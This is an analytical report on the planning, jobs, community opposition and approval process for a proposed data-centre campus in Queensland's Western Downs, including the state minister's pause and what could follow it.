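The economic assessment forecasts 1,400 permanent jobs on the site and another 2,100 elsewhere through the campus's spending. Construction would support 2,120 indirect jobs as well as the 1,500 direct ones. The assessment also forecasts that the finished campus would add about A$760 million a year to Queensland's economy, directly and indirectly. Smith gave a lower figure for permanent jobs, "1000 jobs or more". All of these numbers are for four buildings. Anthropic has leased one of them, and an equal share of the permanent on-site jobs would be about 350.

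The best test would be the payroll of a large data centre that has run for several years. The nearest available comparison is another forecast, for a campus that CDC plans at Marsden Park in Sydney. NSW Government's *Southern Hemisphere’s biggest data centre gets the green light* gave these numbers when the state approved it:

| | Western Downs | Marsden Park |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A$14.5 billion | A$3.1 billion |
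| Construction jobs | 1,500 | 220 |
| Permanent jobs | 1,400 | 265 |
| Permanent jobs per A$1 billion | 97 | 85 |

Zerra's jobs forecast is only slightly higher than CDC's relative to cost. This gives Zerra's forecast only modest support, because both developers have the same reason to be optimistic and neither campus is operating. Charlton's remark that data centres employ remarkably few people suggests the forecast may be too high.

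The application's traffic forecast also casts doubt on the estimate of 1,400 jobs. Once complete, the campus would generate only 86 light-vehicle and four bus movements a day, equivalent to 43 cars and two buses arriving and leaving. With two people in each car and 50 on each bus, fewer than 200 people would reach the site daily. Shift work explains part of the difference, because a data centre runs all week and only some of its staff work on any one day. But it probably does not explain a ratio of seven to one, which suggests that the transport planners underestimated traffic or the economists overestimated employment.

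The water estimate fits the higher jobs figure better. It works out to 16.5 kL a day, or 47 litres for each of 350 workers, which is plausible for toilets, kitchens and cleaning. If only half of them were on site, it would be 94 litres each. A staffing plan listing positions and shifts would be better evidence than either calculation.

Local people would not automatically get the jobs, however many there are. Electricians and mechanics from the district's power stations and gas fields have relevant skills, but other recruits would need training. Smith also pointed out that the council cannot approve or refuse the development on the basis of how many jobs it creates.

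### Who objects and who supports it

EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026) reports that the council received 598 public submissions. Two supported the project, one was neutral, and 595 opposed it or asked for a delay until the developers had cleared certain environmental hurdles. The breakdown comes from a filing lodged on Zerra's behalf. A developer has no reason to exaggerate opposition, so the count is probably reliable, but it combines people who wanted the campus stopped with people who wanted more assessment first.

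About a third of the submissions came from people living within 200 km of the site, roughly 200 people in an area that includes the city of Toowoomba. The project had attracted only five objections in a month before Anthropic was named as its tenant in mid-September. Nearly all the rest arrived in the following eight weeks. The announcement brought national attention to the proposal and may also have drawn people who object to AI companies in general, but these two effects can't be distinguished from the timing.

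A petition against the data centre has gathered almost 25,000 signatures since August, according to AAP. About 35,000 people live in the council area, including children, so many of the people who signed probably live elsewhere.

Neither number measures opinion in the district, because nobody drew a random sample of residents, and angry or worried people are more likely to write to a council than content or indifferent ones. For the same reason, the two supportive submissions don't show how many people want the jobs. The submissions do show which problems matter to those who took part, and the filing for Zerra accepted that many raised "reasonable matters". The submissions' legal effect does not depend on how representative they are.

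The community group Western Downs Says Pause asked for a pause and welcomed the state's decision to delay the project. Its spokesperson, Angela Prenzler, said no level of government had specific legislation "to prevent and mitigate impacts" from such a project.

The mayor and the state government have tried to support the investment while answering the objections. Smith called the promised jobs "massive, for our region" in September but in December backed the delay, saying the community needed confidence that "the right questions have been asked". Bleijie, the deputy premier, said Queensland was open for business but wanted to keep data centres out of "people's backyards" and protect the state's water. McCredie and Meurling explain that in August the state barred data centres from its fast-track for strategic projects while it worked out planning rules for them.

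Zerra told Reuters that the submissions showed people wanted "a greater say in how the project develops", and that it was expanding its community engagement. Anthropic declined to comment at the time. On 1 December AAP reported a joint statement in which the two companies welcomed the delay and promised "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home".

There is reason to take public opposition to data centres seriously. Reuters reports that the property company Goodman Group dropped a Sydney data centre worth about A$1.2 billion in September after a public backlash, and that NEXTDC delayed a Melbourne project amid residents' concerns about energy use.

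## The approvals and the Queensland government's pause

Western Downs Regional Council received the development application on 16 August 2026, and public submissions closed on 11 November. Before construction can start, Zerra needs permission to use the land for a data centre, clearance under federal environment law, foreign investment approval and an agreement to connect to the grid. By early December it had only the environmental clearance, and the state had stopped the council from deciding on the land use.

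### The application before the council

Queensland planning law has no category for data centres, so councils put them in the nearest existing one, usually industry or research and technology, according to Gadens' *Data centre planning approvals in Queensland*. The category can determine how the council assesses the project. In a code assessment, the council checks the plans against written standards, without notifying the public or giving objectors a right of appeal. In an impact assessment, it must give public notice and may consider any relevant matter.

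Large data centres normally need impact assessment, and the public notice at Kogan indicates that this one does too. The council can therefore consider water, traffic, noise and pressure on housing. The site's heavy-industry zoning helps Zerra but does not guarantee approval. State bodies called referral agencies may also review the application. Some can only advise the council, while others can require it to attach conditions.

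Sean reports that the mayor said the council had no deadline, but under the Queensland Government's *Planning Act 2016* (2016), assessment rules set a period for the decision. If the council misses it, the law treats the application as refused. A developer that expects approval usually prefers to give the council more time.

Even if the council approves the project, anyone who lodged a "properly made" submission on time can appeal to the Planning and Environment Court. Gadens notes that they need not show that the project would harm them. Nearly 600 people and groups could have this right, or slightly more if Howland's count of 627 submissions is correct. An approval generally takes effect only once any appeals are over, so one objector could delay construction well after a vote in Zerra's favour.

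### The federal environmental check

A developer refers a project to the federal environment regulator when the project might significantly harm something the EPBC Act protects, such as a threatened species or a listed wetland. The regulator decides whether the project is a "controlled action", which needs a full assessment and then an approval. Otherwise, the project can go ahead under this law without either.

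Zerra's referral, number 2026/10667, began on 28 September. According to Sean, the National Environmental Protection Agency found on 25 November that the campus was not a controlled action. That finding was probably easier to reach for a cattle feedlot than for uncleared bush.

The agency found that Zerra did not need an environmental approval, although *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval* (Howland, 2026) and AAP both described the finding as one. The finding does not address the campus's electricity demand, emissions or effect on local rents, because the EPBC Act does not list those as protected matters. Water use would count mainly if it threatened something on the list.

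The finding applies to the four-building project that Zerra described. If Zerra added the gas plant it has not ruled out, or the two extra buildings in its engineers' electrical design, it might have to make another referral.

The check took 58 days. Under the Expectations, federal regulators give priority to closely aligned projects, but it is not known whether this helped Zerra, and there are two reasons to doubt it. The decision took about twice the 20 business days that the EPBC Act allowed for referrals for most of its history. Zerra had also only promised to align on energy, and had not yet named any new wind or solar farm that it would support.

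### The minister's direction

On 27 November, two days after the federal finding, Queensland's deputy premier and planning minister, Jarrod Bleijie, directed the council not to decide the application for 60 business days. He published the direction in an extraordinary issue of the Government Gazette.

The pause fits the power in section 95(1)(b) of the Planning Act, which lets the minister order a council to leave an application undecided for at least 20 business days. He does not have to consult anyone first, and the council must obey. He can use the power only where a project involves a "state interest", and he must name that interest and give his reasons in the direction.

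A state interest is easy to establish. EDO NQ's *An alternative way to challenge development*, a 2019 guide from an environmental legal centre, defines it as anything the minister considers to affect the economy or environment of Queensland or part of it, or the interest in making the planning system work as Parliament intended. A campus that could use a fifth of the state's electricity easily qualifies.

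According to AAP, the direction was meant to allow further assessment of the project's economic and environmental impact against the state interest. It called the campus "a complex and significant project" because of its potential social, economic and environmental effects, including on electricity supply and water security.

Much of this wording is standard. In January 2025 Bleijie paused three wind farm applications under the same section. That notice, the Queensland Government Gazette's *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (2025), also described "complex and significant projects" with potential social, economic and environmental impacts. The references to electricity supply and water security are therefore better evidence of the government's concerns at Kogan than the rest of the sentence. People in the district were also thinking about water. Whiteman had described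 the first rain in months there in late October.

*Anthropic首个澳洲数据中心遇阻* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Reuters story, says the state also wanted time to finish a planning framework for weighing the project's effects on power, water and the local community. Howland reports that the state is considering "calling in" the application, which would take the decision away from the council. All three purposes are compatible, because the minister could finish the framework, assess the campus against it and then choose who should decide.

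The minister must also table a report in the state parliament within 14 sitting days, explaining what he considered. The report may not come until after the pause has ended, since parliaments sit little over the summer. The equivalent report for the wind farms, the Queensland Government's *Report to the Legislative Assembly*, listed a briefing note and a preliminary assessment by department officers among the material Bleijie had read. A similar list for Western Downs would show whether officials had already found particular faults in the application.

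### When the pause ends

The pause is 60 business days, which excludes weekends and public holidays. For planning decisions, Queensland also excludes the days between 26 December and 1 January. The pause is therefore longer than the "60-day freeze" or "two-month stay" that AAP reported.

If the count starts on Monday 30 November, the first business day after the direction, the sixtieth business day is Tuesday 2 March 2027, just over three months after the direction. Sixty calendar days would have ended on 26 January. The count includes 19 business days before Christmas, resumes on 4 January and skips the Australia Day holiday on 26 January.

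The formal process stops during the pause and would resume on 3 March where it left off. The time limit on the council's decision also stops running, so Zerra cannot treat the delay as a refusal. Officials can still work on the project informally, and Bleijie said the government would keep working with the council on the assessment.

### What the minister can do next

The pause could end before March if the minister acts earlier. The Planning Act gives him these main choices:

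| Choice | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Let the pause run out | The council's process resumes on 3 March | Council |
| Order a decision | The council must decide within a set period of at least 20 business days | Council |
| Set terms | The council must attach particular conditions to any approval, or give only a preliminary approval, which does not permit work to start | Council, within those terms |
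| Call in the application | The minister takes over, and may ask the council to do some or all of the assessment | Minister |

The Act does not expressly rule out a second pause, but the minister loses the power to call in the application once the stated period ends. Without a pause, the minister can normally call in a project even after a council has decided it.

Before calling in the application, the minister must notify the council, Zerra, the referral agencies and every known submitter, and consider their comments. According to EDO NQ, recipients must have at least five days to respond. To call in the application by 2 March, Bleijie would therefore have to send the notices by about late February, including to the hundreds of people who made submissions.

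The minister would then have 30 business days to decide, or 50 with an extension. If he called in the application on the last possible day and went straight to the decision stage, his decision would come between mid-April and mid-May 2027. It would come later if he sent the process back to an earlier step, such as another round of public notice.

A minister deciding a called-in application may consider anything he thinks relevant and can ignore the advice of referral agencies. Bleijie could therefore consider household power prices or the promised jobs, which the mayor says the council cannot base its decision on.

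A call-in would end any appeal already under way, and neither objectors nor Zerra could appeal to the Planning and Environment Court against the minister's decision. Objectors could still seek judicial review, in which a court checks whether the decision was lawful and fairly made, but not whether it was the best one. If the minister approved the campus, Zerra would avoid a possibly long court case, so a call-in could be its quickest route to final approval.

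A call-in can go against the developer. EDO NQ says outcomes range from unrestricted approval to refusal, and that approval with conditions is common. It gives the example of a nine-storey building proposed near a turtle nesting area at Bargara, on the Queensland coast. The minister called in the application, limited the building to six storeys and required design features to reduce the light reaching the beach. For Western Downs, a comparable condition might be a binding limit on water use, which Zerra's design should be able to meet once the campus is running.

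### What happened to the paused wind farms

Bleijie's pause of the three wind farms was supposed to last four months, but it lasted less than seven weeks for Bungaban, which is partly in the Western Downs council area. The Queensland Government's *Minister's directions and notices* records that on 5 March 2025 he ordered his department's chief executive to decide the Bungaban application. The chief executive approved it with conditions. In April Bleijie ordered a decision on a second wind farm, Wongalee, but by mid-month the government had not listed one for the third.

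The example shows that a pause can end early and be followed by an approval, but one wind farm decision is weak evidence of how likely that is for a data centre. The cases also differ in ways that could matter. The wind farm applications were already with a state official, and the public had not had a formal chance to object. At Kogan, an elected council decides, and nearly 600 submissions have already come in.

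### The state's new rules

The criteria in the state's planned rules are expected to include community support, effects on the grid and water availability, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Australie : le projet de centre de données d'Anthropic suspendu* (2026). It is unclear whether the rules will apply to applications already lodged with councils. When Queensland moved decisions on large batteries from councils to the state, some applications that councils had received but not yet decided became invalid on the day the rules took effect, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Queensland government says it, not councils, will decide on battery storage projects*. If the government did the same with data centres, Zerra might have to lodge its application again and repeat the public notice. The government could avoid this with transitional terms that sent existing applications straight to the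 state.

For certain types of development, Queensland's Planning Act already requires a social impact assessment and provides for a community benefit agreement, in which a developer promises the local council money or services. The government can add types of development by regulation, so it may not need a new Act to cover data centres. Western Downs Regional Council has already signed a community benefit agreement with the battery company Eku Energy.

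Such a requirement could cover housing for the permanent staff, which Zerra's plans don't include. It would probably take months to complete, because the developer would have to study the effects on the district and negotiate with the council.

### The responses, and the welcome in September

The direction came ten weeks after Premier David Crisafulli welcomed Anthropic's lease as a historic agreement. The government's position changed less than it seems, because the state's rules for data centres were already unfinished when Crisafulli spoke, and he had no power to promise an approval that belonged to the council. The public response did change, as nearly all the objections arrived after Anthropic's name became public.

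The government may have issued the direction to take the objections more seriously, or to take a project it supports away from a council facing local anger. Bleijie stressed in his statement that Queensland was "open for business", which suggests he was not preparing to refuse the project.

Mayor Andrew Smith supported the pause and wanted developers to propose "appropriate solutions" before anyone made a decision. The pause gives his council more time, and it may not have to choose between a very large investment and hundreds of objectors.

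Angela Prenzler, of the group Western Downs Says Pause, urged the state government to listen to local people. Her group got the delay it wanted, but its members could lose their right of appeal if the minister calls in the application.

Zerra and Anthropic welcomed the pause in a joint statement, which called the Western Downs one of the best places in Australia to build AI infrastructure. They said they were confident they would continue working with the state and the council and, according to 凤凰网, agreed that the project was complex and significant. Criticising the minister who might decide their application would have been unwise, even though developers rarely welcome a three-month delay. The companies may also prefer clear state rules to a council approval that objectors could challenge in court.

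### Grid connection and other permits

Zerra needs a connection agreement with Powerlink to join the campus to the grid, whatever the council or the minister decides. Powerlink has to work out whether the lines and transformers around Braemar can carry the extra load, what equipment the campus must install to avoid disturbing other customers, and which parts of the grid need strengthening. Gadens advises developers to approach Powerlink early, because some of its transmission corridors are short of capacity.

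It is unclear how far Zerra has progressed with Powerlink on the grid connection. The nearby substation shortens the new line, but the wider network must still be able to bring enough power to Braemar on a hot evening. Zerra and Powerlink can continue this work during the pause, so the pause need not delay the connection by three months. Zerra may still hesitate to order expensive transformers before it knows whether it can build.

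The state's pause does not stop the federal Treasurer from deciding on foreign investment approval, which was also outstanding in late November.

The project would then need smaller permits, including building and plumbing approvals, which mostly concern safety and construction standards. Zerra might need permission to use the feedlot's water for a different purpose. The first-stage batteries might be large enough to fall under the state's battery rules, unless the law treats them as part of the data centre. An on-site gas plant would probably need a separate planning application.

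Planning approval would not require Zerra to build. The company would have six years to start using the site as a data centre before the approval lapsed, unless the approval set a different period, and it could apply for more time. Under the six-year default, an approval in April 2027 would last until April 2033. Zerra could use that time to find tenants for the other three buildings, or wait if the lease with Anthropic fell through.
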